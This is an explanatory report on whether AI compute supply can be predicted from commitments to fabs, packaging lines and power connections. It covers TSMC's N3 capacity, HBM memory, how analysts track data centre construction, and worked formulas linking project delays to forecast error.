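# How far ahead fab, packaging and power commitments make AI compute supply predictable

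## What AI compute is made from and who forecasts its supply

AI compute is the computing capacity companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at the same time. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Making more of them requires factories, packaging lines and electricity connections, which take months or years to build. Some people who follow that construction say they can therefore forecast AI compute supply, the capacity that becomes usable in a given period, well before it arrives.

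### From wafer to working chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to a manufacturer, nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers create each chip for one process node, which is one generation of a manufacturer's technology. Nodes have names in nanometres, but the number no longer matches the size of any particular feature. TSMC calls its 3 nm family N3.

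Chips are made in a fab, a factory that builds them on silicon wafers, which are polished discs usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch the pattern into the material underneath. They repeat this layer by layer, through hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them. For the finest layers, the fab needs an EUV tool, an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit, all of this takes place in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled conditions. Cleanroom space also limits output, because a manufacturer needs free floor space to add machines.

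The finished wafers then usually go to a separate plant, which belongs either to a specialist contractor or to the chip manufacturer itself. There machines cut each wafer into rectangular chips, called dies, and test them. Some dies fail. Yield is the share that work, and Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85 per cent for advanced nodes, lower for larger dies. Its researchers convert finished chips into wafers with a short formula:

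wafers needed = finished chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies, each finished chip uses one die, and 95 per cent survive packaging. At a die yield of 70 per cent, a million finished chips take about 25,000 wafers. At 50 per cent, they take about 35,000. A forecaster who knows exactly how many wafers a fab will process must therefore still estimate yield to predict the number of finished chips.

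Each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies wired vertically through the silicon, to supply the processor with data quickly enough. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. The amount per chip has risen from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, to 288 in its later B300, so the same memory output supports far fewer of the newer chips.

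TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that carries data between them. If a package fails at this stage, the plant scraps both the processor and the memory. Packages that pass go through further tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, and that its logic wafer (the wafer that carries the processor dies) leaves the fab about two weeks before that. These times apply to existing production lines, and adding a line takes much longer.

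Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and the boards in racks. The most common rack for Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. The racks go into a data centre, which supplies networking, storage, cooling and electricity. The chips can't run until the site has a grid connection or generators. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, puts a site's total power needs at roughly twice the chips' rated power, while a separate Epoch AI estimate uses a multiplier of 2.5 and arrives at about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold as of 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

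Very few firms control each of these stages. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced-node capacity, with Samsung and Intel far behind, and ASML has no competitor in EUV. The work is close to atomic scale and takes years to learn, so most designers have concluded that it is cheaper to buy from TSMC than to develop the same expertise. Huawei is the main exception, because American export controls forced it to develop a separate manufacturing chain. This concentration helps forecasters, who can follow most of the chain through the accounts and building sites of a handful of companies. It also means that one company's misjudgement affects the world total.

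Output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage, called the binding constraint. That stage changes, so a forecast that tracks only one stage can miss it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory were scarce, but AI chip designers could still get more logic dies from the capacity used for phones and computers. A year later, the designers were all moving to N3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and described wafer fabrication as the dominant bottleneck, with packaging easing.

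### Chips, gigawatts and operations per second

Forecasters measure AI compute in chips, gigawatts or operations per second. Chips are the simplest unit, and they are what factories ship. Gigawatts are useful to people who build data centres and sign power contracts. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. Operations per second come closest to measuring the work the hardware can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

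Comparisons of AI compute supply can depend heavily on whether it is measured in chips, megawatts or H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Nvidia shipped 147,645 A100 chips in early 2022. At 400 watts each, those chips have a rated power of 59 megawatts, and their computing power is 46,554 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, uses about 1,000 watts but does roughly three times as much computation per watt. The same 59 megawatts would therefore power only about 59,000 B200s, which would provide around 140,000 H100-equivalents.

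Computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips from one quarter to the next when a designer changes generation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture for Google, rose by about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power in them doubled. Estimates of past supply also depend on which generations were shipped. When You and colleagues revised their TPU figures in January 2026, mainly by assuming that Google had moved to newer models sooner, the estimated number of chips rose by 5 per cent and the estimated computing power by 36 per cent. To forecast supply in operations per second, a forecaster therefore needs to know which chips the wafers or megawatts will go into, as well as how many are coming.

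Even operations per second is only a rated figure, and running a large model often depends more on memory and communication between chips than on arithmetic. Using a newer index that accounts for both, Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Stock and flow

The stock of AI compute is all the capacity installed at a given date, and the flow is the capacity companies add in a year. The flow has grown very quickly. Measured in operations per second, the capacity that chip designers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023.

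At that rate of growth, forecasting the stock of AI compute mostly means forecasting new deliveries. If each year's additions are 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year accounts for 60 per cent of everything ever sold, and next year's additions will be one and a half times the entire existing stock. Most of the compute that will exist in a year's time has therefore not yet been delivered, and retirements of old chips hardly affect the total. An error of 20 per cent in next year's additions would cause an error of about 12 per cent in the stock at the end of that year.

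Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. If it takes longer, fewer were running. The stock sold also came to about 20 million when counted in chips, but only because older, weaker models happened to offset newer, stronger ones.

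### The forecasters and what they sell

Company planners have the best information about future supply. TSMC's planners know which tools they have ordered, and those at Nvidia and the large cloud companies know how much capacity they have reserved. Outsiders learn some of this from company accounts and investor calls. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*, an analyst's note, reports that Broadcom expects to supply 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in the following year and another 10 gigawatts the year after, and more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in its 2028 financial year. Such statements are useful evidence because Broadcom has to place the manufacturing orders, but they also help its share price, and planned deliveries can still be late.

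Equipment analysts look further back in the supply chain. They track sales by ASML and other toolmakers and try to establish which fab each machine is going to, because tool deliveries limit how many wafers a fab can process. Investment banks make similar forecasts from packaging capacity. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used estimates of each customer's share of TSMC's CoWoS wafers to predict that Amazon would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate that the figure was about 2 million, though their evidence on Amazon is thin.

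SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel, covers the whole supply chain. Its best-documented product is the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 sites and has forecasts to 2032. Analysts start with property records and permits, which appear in county files before any building work. They then use frequent satellite images to see when a builder has graded the land and put up steel. They estimate how much power the finished site will take from the size of its cooling plant and generator yard, and use utility filings and freedom-of-information requests to check whether the electricity has arrived. They compare the results with their forecast of chip shipments to find out whether buildings or chips will run short.

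SemiAnalysis sells this work to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors. One of its staff said in a talk published by InfoQ that selling research products is the core of the business, so the firm has a strong commercial interest in being thought accurate. SemiAnalysis wrote in an article on Google's TPUs that its paying clients learned of a large rise in TPU orders in early August, and of Anthropic's part in it in September, before the companies confirmed the deal in October. If that is right, it is good evidence that orders are visible some months ahead. But a firm chooses which successes to advertise, and outsiders cannot check the rest of a forecast they have not paid for.

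Epoch AI's data team publishes its estimates and methods for free, although the organisation also sells research and advice. The team works mostly from company accounts, dividing a designer's revenue by an estimated price per chip and checking the result against whatever the company has disclosed. For most chips, the top of its 90 per cent interval is about twice the bottom. Even for Nvidia, the designer it knows best, its count of Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025 was about 15 per cent below the number Nvidia's chief executive gave. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many chips there are now, which limits how precise any forecast can be.

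These observers are not fully independent. You and colleagues rely on SemiAnalysis for much of their estimate of Huawei's output and for the growth of Trainium, so agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it seems. Observers also sometimes disagree about construction that is visible in satellite images. The data firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity expected in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that its satellite images showed more than 5 gigawatts at two companies alone. SemiAnalysis sells a competing product, so its reply should be treated with some caution, but anyone with the right images can count the buildings.

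All these forecasters can draw on the money companies spend long before the compute arrives. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, said that a large part of Google's capital spending for the year was going on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and on data centres for 2027. In the same month Chiam and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, judged that it would be another two years before TSMC could add enough capacity to meet demand, because it first had to build the cleanrooms. They also wrote that demand had caught TSMC "flat-footed", so the company with the closest view of the order book had misjudged demand even though it knew its own capacity.

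This report examines the claim that the supply of AI compute can be predicted a year or more ahead, because it has to come from fabs, packaging lines and power connections that already exist or are under construction. Demand can't be predicted in the same way, since it depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do and what people will pay for them. Supply in later years can't be either, since it depends on factories and power plants that no company has yet decided to build.

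## What it means for supply to be predictable

The claim that AI compute supply is predictable rests on four premises that depend on lead time. Lead time is the time from a decision to add capacity until that capacity produces at volume.

1. Whatever capacity exists on a given date, someone started work on it at least one lead time earlier.
2. Forecasters can observe these starts.
3. Projects under way arrive roughly on time and at their planned output.
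4. No quicker route adds or removes much capacity.

If all four are true, a forecaster can put bounds on supply for any date less than one lead time away.

### How the argument can fail

The first premise is close to true by definition, and the 2026 memory shortage illustrates it. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and held off building fabs. They started again only after prices rose, and Patel expected the new fabs to make little difference before late 2027 or 2028, because each takes about two years to build. The weak point is the lead time a forecaster assumes. Patel estimates two to three years for a fab and less than a year for a data centre, and says Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months. If a forecaster assumes twelve months and a builder needs only eight, sites that nobody has started yet can open within the forecast period. The shortest lead time anyone has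 achieved is therefore a safer assumption than the usual one.

Large building sites are easy to observe, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a tracking project much like SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI can date individual expansions, such as the growth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. Construction in China is harder to follow. When asked how many DUV tools (older lithography machines that use deep-ultraviolet light) China could make in 2030, Patel suggested about 100 a year but called it "a shot in the dark". A forecaster who misses hidden projects will underestimate supply.

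Projects that run late or underdeliver cause the opposite error. Patel said data centre delays had left some cloud companies short of the capacity they had promised to sell, and named Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft among the companies with delays. Even a fab that opens on schedule can produce fewer working chips than planned if yield is poor.

Capacity can also grow without new construction. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT the chip industry was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and that chip factories can switch easily to new designs. A forecaster who counted only new fabs in 2022 would have missed this capacity. Patel thinks little of it is left, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. An earthquake or an export ban, for example, can also remove capacity quickly.

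An upper bound on supply fails if forecasters miss projects or manufacturers convert other capacity to AI. Delays don't invalidate it, because they only reduce supply. A lower bound has to allow for delays, poor yields and sudden losses, so it is usually harder to establish.

### How far ahead is the horizon?

"Predictable" needs a number. The predictability horizon is the longest interval ahead at which a forecaster's 80 per cent range for supply is still narrow enough, where "narrow enough" means that the top of the range divided by the bottom stays below some chosen ratio. With a ratio of 1.5:

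horizon = the largest h for which top(t) ÷ bottom(t) < 1.5 at every t up to h

Here top(t) and bottom(t) are the ends of the range for supply t years from now. If top(t) is 1.5 times bottom(t), a central estimate of 20 gigawatts has a range of about 16.3 to 24.5 gigawatts. The choice of 1.5 is arbitrary, and someone planning a power station might want 1.2. A forecaster can make the horizon look longer by stating ranges that are too narrow. About 80 per cent of outcomes should fall inside the ranges, and only a record of past forecasts can show whether they do.

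The total stock of compute is predictable further ahead than annual additions to it. Suppose the stock is now 1 unit and next year's additions will be between 1.22 and 1.84 units, where the high end is 1.5 times the low end. The stock at the end of the year will then be between 2.22 and 2.84 units, where the high end is only 1.28 times the low end. A forecaster can therefore fail the test on additions but pass it comfortably on the stock.

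For some chips the horizon is zero, because outsiders don't know even past sales to within a factor of 1.5. If errors are lognormal, Epoch AI's typical 90 per cent interval corresponds to an 80 per cent range with a top-to-bottom ratio of about 1.7. The estimates are much more precise for some designers than for others. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold between 676,000 and 930,000 H100s and H200s, a ratio of 1.4, but its range for Google's TPU v5e is 216,000 to 535,000, a ratio of 2.5. The world total is easier to estimate, since Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the computing power and errors for different designers partly cancel.

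Tracking construction is useful only if it predicts supply better than extending the recent trend does. Extending the sixfold growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2023 into 2024 would have overestimated that year's additions by a factor of about 2.4. Since 2024, growth has been steady enough for a simple trend to predict it well. Knowledge of fabs and power contracts is most useful when the trend is about to change.

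### Ceilings and central estimates

A forecaster can predict either a ceiling, which is the most that could be supplied by a given date no matter how much buyers would pay, or a central estimate, which is the amount the forecaster expects to be supplied. The two can be predicted different distances ahead. A forecaster can set a ceiling by finding one stage of the supply chain that nobody can expand in time. A central estimate requires forecasting every stage, how much of each will go to AI rather than phones and computers, and how much AI companies will want to buy.

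The ceiling's horizon is therefore usually longer, but knowing the ceiling well can still leave actual supply very uncertain. Patel calculates that the world's EUV tools could support about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 if they were used for nothing else, though he doesn't expect them to be. That ceiling would be correct whether the industry supplied 50 gigawatts or 150. By 2035, he says, the error bars are so large that it is hard to make any estimate.

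The ceiling and the central estimate are close during a shortage, because buyers take everything the supply chain can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a crunch is likely near if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work with long documents and histories. While a shortage lasts, a forecaster can largely ignore demand and focus on capacity. If demand weakens, supply can fall well below the ceiling, and the central estimate becomes only as predictable as demand.

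Even in a shortage, demand affects supply several years later, because suppliers build for the demand they expect. Patel describes a chain in which AI companies know how much they need, Nvidia builds slightly less than that, and Nvidia's suppliers build less again, in some cases half. Each supplier doubts its customers' forecasts. A central estimate for three years ahead therefore depends on how much demand toolmakers and memory companies expect now, as well as how much they can physically build.

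### A small example with three stages

Since the slowest stage limits the whole chain, supply in a year is the smallest of the amounts that the stages can support:

supply = min(logic, packaging, power)

Fab, packaging and power commitments must be in the same unit. Patel estimates, for instance, that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, so a forecaster can convert a fab's wafer output into gigawatts.

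The table below gives invented figures for new data centre capacity, in gigawatts per year, as seen from the start of Year 1. Logic takes three years to add, power two and packaging one. "Open" means that a decision made now could still raise the figure in time, and the example assumes that companies could raise it by any amount.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (three years to add) | 20 | 24 | 30 |
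| Power (two years) | 18 | 22 | open |
| Packaging (one year) | 14 | open | open |
| Ceiling | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Supply if nobody starts anything more | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In Year 1 it is too late to expand any stage, and packaging limits supply to 14 gigawatts even though it is the quickest to expand. By Year 2 companies can have new packaging lines ready, so power becomes the limit, at 22 gigawatts. By Year 3 they can have added power too, which leaves only logic fixed and limits supply to 30 gigawatts. From Year 4 they can expand all three, and the limit depends on how fast they can build fabs and tools. A stage that is quicker to expand can therefore limit supply before the slowest one does. This fits Patel's account of recent years, in which the earlier bottlenecks were packaging, power and data centres, all of which have shorter lead times than the fabs now holding the industry back.

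The example also has a different horizon for each kind of forecast. The forecaster knows the ceiling exactly for three years, but actual supply in Year 2 could be anywhere from 14 to 22 gigawatts. The highest figure is 1.57 times the lowest, and in Year 3 it is 2.1 times the lowest. These ranges span the extremes rather than an 80 per cent interval, but to narrow them the forecaster has to predict how many packaging lines companies will order, which requires predicting demand.

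Chips can pile up when power is short. Suppose packaging rises to 26 gigawatts in Year 2. The industry can then make chips for 24 gigawatts, which is all that logic allows, but there is electricity for only 22. Chips for the other 2 gigawatts go into storage. If Year 3 has power to spare, companies can install them alongside 30 gigawatts of new chips and add 32 in total, which is more than the table's ceiling. A better formula for one year's installations is therefore:

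installed = min(power, new chips + stored chips)

Chip sales in this example overstate the usable capacity added in Year 2 and understate it in Year 3. Unlike chips, unused factory time can't be stored. In Year 1 the fabs can make logic for 6 gigawatts more than the packaging lines can handle, and they will use the spare time for other products or leave it idle.

Uncertainty about several stages also lowers expected supply. If three stages each have an independent, even chance of reaching 20 gigawatts, the chance that all three reach it is only one in eight. A forecaster who takes the central estimate for each stage and reports the smallest will therefore tend to overestimate supply, particularly when the estimates are close together.

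### How delay becomes error in quantity

When capacity is growing quickly, a short delay causes a large shortfall. If the stock of compute grows by a factor of g each year and every project arrives d months late, the forecast is g^(d/12) times the actual stock. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a three-month delay makes the forecast 1.27 times the actual stock, so the stock is 21 per cent below the forecast. A six-month delay raises the factor to 1.61 and the shortfall to 38 per cent.

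Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the figure of 2.6 and calls it growth in compute capacity. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, it compares the peak 8-bit operations per second of all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with the same total a year later. It therefore measures the stock of chips that designers have sold, including any not yet switched on. The growth rate of the flow gives almost the same conversion.

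Other measures of AI compute have grown faster, so a delay of the same length matters more for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Growth per year | Error from three months' delay | Error from six months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
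| World additions since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| World stock, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| World stock during 2025 | 3 | 1.32 | 1.73 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| World capacity for running AI agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 1.46 | 2.14 |

The errors are smaller when supply is measured in gigawatts, because power grows more slowly than computing capacity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each year that its computing capacity quadrupled.

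These factors apply if all the capacity is late. If a fifth of it slips by six months and the rest arrives on time, the stock is only about 8 per cent below the forecast. Independent delays at many sites largely average out, but a common cause, such as a fault in one new generation of Nvidia chips, could hold up data centres worldwide.

If data centres always opened three months late, forecasters could adjust their dates and the delay would do no harm to the forecast. Delays make supply harder to predict when their length varies, and the formula can be reversed to calculate how much variation is tolerable. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to about five months. If the industry as a whole might be anywhere from on time to five months late, that uncertainty alone uses up the whole margin. For a fab that takes three years to build, five months is an overrun of only about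 14 per cent.

Forecasters can make a similar error by comparing stages of production without allowing for the lag between them. Epoch AI notes that a chip sold in the second quarter may contain memory and packaging from the first. If capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, a mismatch of one quarter throws the comparison off by about 25%.

### Which signs count as a start?

A forecaster looking for starts should count commitments. A commitment is a step that is costly to reverse and makes later capacity likely, such as a fab under construction, a tool on order or a signed power contract. Announcements, order backlogs and guidance are easier to find but often weaker evidence.

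An announcement states an intention and may be easy to withdraw. Elon Musk has said he wants a fab that can process a million wafers a month, larger than any existing fab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030. Neither plan adds capacity until someone pays for buildings and machines. Patel recalls that suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it had the money, but changed their minds after it raised some. The funding was better evidence of future capacity than the original plans.

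An order backlog, which is what customers have ordered but not yet received, can be a real commitment. Patel says that buyers sign orders they can't cancel and may pay deposits, and that Nvidia obtained most of TSMC's 3 nm supply partly because it signalled its needs much earlier than Google or Amazon. Firm orders give a manufacturer a reason to build, but they don't prove that it has started. A backlog also grows when deliveries are late, so a larger one may mean less supply in the near term. And customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, the chip analyst Stacy Rasgon says that semiconductor companies can't see final demand clearly from the back of the supply chain, and that the signals get noisier when supply is tight.

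Guidance is a company's forecast of its own results. The company knows far more than outsiders, but it can easily revise the forecast, and it usually gives the figure in money. Revenue can rise when output doesn't. Patel said in March 2026 that memory prices had tripled, so a memory maker could forecast much higher revenue without planning to make more chips. Capital spending is also hard to match to a year's capacity. Patel puts the four largest cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 at about $600 billion, but some of that pays for capacity in later years, and some of the spending on 2026 capacity took place in 2025.

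The statement that a product is "sold out through 2027" is the hardest to interpret, because it means customers have claimed all the capacity but doesn't specify how much capacity there will be. A manufacturer is sold out whether it can package chips for 10 gigawatts and has orders for 10, or can package chips for 20 and has orders for 20. LongYield (2026) wrote in the investment newsletter *The AI Compute Backlog Is Deeper* that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was fully allocated until at least the middle of 2027. Even if that is right, a forecaster can't infer from it how many chips TSMC will package.

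More information sometimes makes it possible to estimate a quantity. LongYield also reports a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs and delivery times of 36 to 52 weeks. If Nvidia fills orders in sequence and at a steady rate, these figures imply output of 3.6 to 5.2 million chips a year. The source is weak, so this estimate is only an illustration. It describes how fast Nvidia is filling existing orders and doesn't cover new production lines. Delivery time also differs from the lead time for building capacity, because it can lengthen simply when more customers place orders.

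Customers can trade places in the queue without changing supply. Patel describes buyers who secured gas turbines between 2023 and 2025, before others noticed the power shortage, and can now charge a high price for deploying them. Resale changes who gets a turbine, though high prices may eventually lead manufacturers to make more.

A manufacturer that is "sold out" may still be able to supply a little more. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity, TSMC said it was sold out but could perhaps find another 5 to 10 per cent for 2026. That increase fits easily within a ratio of 1.5. If the orders are firm and the manufacturer's planned output is known, a sold-out line is good evidence that weak demand won't reduce supply during that period, so the central estimate for that stage can be close to its ceiling. The chips could still be late or have to wait for electricity.

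## Chip and memory factories and the machines inside them

Fabs take longer to build than anything else in the AI supply chain, so they should let forecasters predict supply furthest ahead. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that a new fab usually takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to its planned output. A fab that TSMC decided to build at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

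### From an empty site to full output

A chipmaker first needs land, permits, water and a large electricity supply. Getting these is quickest where the company already has fabs, as TSMC does in Taiwan's Tainan Science Park, and slower in the United States. Thubron (*TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time" before they can*) reported in June 2026 that delays to environmental permits and a shortage of workers were making it hard for TSMC to place 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity there as planned.

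Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, where ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. Patel estimates that a memory fab takes about two years to build and thinks Elon Musk could finish a cleanroom in one or two years.

Chipmakers order their tools long before the building is ready. An EUV tool costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML assembles and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several aircraft, then reassembles and retests it, which takes many months. TSMC's finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company plans with toolmakers well in advance and expected no bottleneck. However, its forecast of tool purchases for 2026 nearly doubled in about six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026).

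Once the tools arrive, engineers connect them to power, gas and water, run test wafers and adjust the process until the chips meet customers' specifications, a step the industry calls qualification. This work can take more than a year. TSMC said in mid-April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later.

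Companies usually announce the date when volume production starts, but a fab makes few wafers at first. If a fab starts in April 2027 and its output rises steadily to the full rate over 18 months, it will produce 19 per cent of a full year's output in 2027 and 81 per cent in 2028. If it starts six months late, those shares fall to 2 per cent and 50 per cent. A delay like this therefore reduces supply most in the year after the fab was due to open. Next year's output depends mainly on fabs that are already running.

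Wei also said in July that TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, the successor to its 2 nm node, build the capacity and ramp it up. That figure includes research, so it is a better guide to when a new generation of chips can arrive than to how quickly TSMC can add wafers on an existing process.

Upgrading an existing fab avoids the work of acquiring land, getting permits and building a shell. About two years is a reasonable allowance for a large upgrade, since toolmakers need time to build the machines and the Arizona fab needed more than a year after its building was finished. Converting existing tools can be quicker. TSMC is switching some of its 5 nm tools to 3 nm production, which gives AI chip designers more of the 3 nm capacity they want but reduces 5 nm output. But Patel says that even moving a memory fab to the next generation of memory takes a lot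 of new equipment, and that nobody can quickly turn a logic fab into a memory fab.

Free cleanroom space therefore determines how far ahead a forecaster can put an upper limit on wafer output. A chipmaker with an empty cleanroom can add wafers in about two years or less, but if all its cleanrooms are full, it has to build another first, so the limit holds for longer.

### What outsiders can see before a fab opens

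TSMC's plans for its 3 nm node, N3, are a good test of whether outsiders can observe new capacity in time. In July 2026 TSMC listed three additional N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October, Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reported that the company would build another in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, less than the two to three years that Wei says a fab takes. TSMC had probably already begun the building or had planned it for another purpose. It had nearly 20 projects under way worldwide to choose from, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

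A forecaster who relied on TSMC's July list would have missed this fab and underestimated maximum N3 output. The error would have been small for 2028, because a fab that opens in the spring produces so little in its first year, but much larger for 2029. Company announcements gave somewhat less than two years' notice of this fab, and someone watching the building site could have known earlier.

Outsiders can estimate total floor space earlier than the output of a particular node, because they can't tell from a building which chips it will make. TSMC only recently decided to use its second Japanese fab for N3. For the second Arizona fab, TSMC specified 3 nm on its April and July calls, while Focus Taiwan reports 2 nm, with production starting in the third quarter of 2027. The call transcripts are the better evidence, though TSMC may have changed its plan since.

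Customers know more about future supply than outsiders do. They now begin working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need capacity, according to TSMC remarks posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. But some of TSMC's own plans are still open. In July it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which Wei said would probably mean four or more additional fabs. Asked when they would open, he said there was a plan but no firm schedule, because the timing depended on the market. Forecasters shouldn't yet count those fabs as supply for any particular year.

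### Why floor space limits N3 in 2026 and 2027

The shortage of N3 wafers in 2026 comes from low investment several years earlier. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI boom started in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. A fab takes two to three years to build, so most of what TSMC started in 2025 can't produce much before 2028. TSMC spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025 and by July planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone.

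TSMC's usual practice made the shortage worse. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once that node reaches its planned size, and it reserves land in Taiwan for the newest node, which has to be close to its research teams. So TSMC had little space ready when AI chip designers all moved to N3. It expected the new Tainan fab to start in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half and Japan in 2028. If each takes one to two years to reach full output, none will do so before 2028.

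In the meantime, TSMC is getting more from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run N3 at more than 100 per cent of rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some process steps to other fabs. TSMC is also closing two old smaller-wafer fabs and will use the space to support advanced chips. These measures can't replace new buildings. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will take 86 per cent of N3 output in 2027, largely by displacing phone chips, and that N3 supply will be even tighter than in 2026.

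TSMC's revenue forecasts give a rough idea of how much extra output existing fabs can produce. In April 2026 the company expected revenue to grow by more than 30 per cent that year. It raised the forecast to slightly above 40 per cent in July and, as Focus Taiwan reports, to 44 per cent in October. Revenue at 44 per cent growth is 11 per cent higher than at 30 per cent. Some of that difference must come from prices and from selling a larger share of expensive wafers, so the number of wafers probably exceeded expectations by less. A forecast of total output based on known fabs would have stayed well within the ratio of 1.5 used earlier to define the horizon.

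A sudden loss of output is harder to foresee. In April, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May. TSMC expected no near-term disruption, but it had fabs planned in Taiwan for 2028, and the gas supply had been publicly confirmed only a month or two ahead.

### Memory needs more wafers and has the same shortage of space

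A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, according to Patel. That is three times the number of 3 nm logic wafers it needs. Memory makers could buy more tools in 2026, but they have nowhere to put them because they stopped building fabs when prices were low. Micron has bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to expand at their existing sites. Both approaches save construction time, but the buildings still need new equipment.

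A forecaster can't tell how much HBM a company will make just from how many memory wafers it can process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio will approach four with HBM4, the generation used in Rubin. If the ratio goes from three to four, the same wafers yield a quarter less HBM. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have 50 per cent more than Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin.

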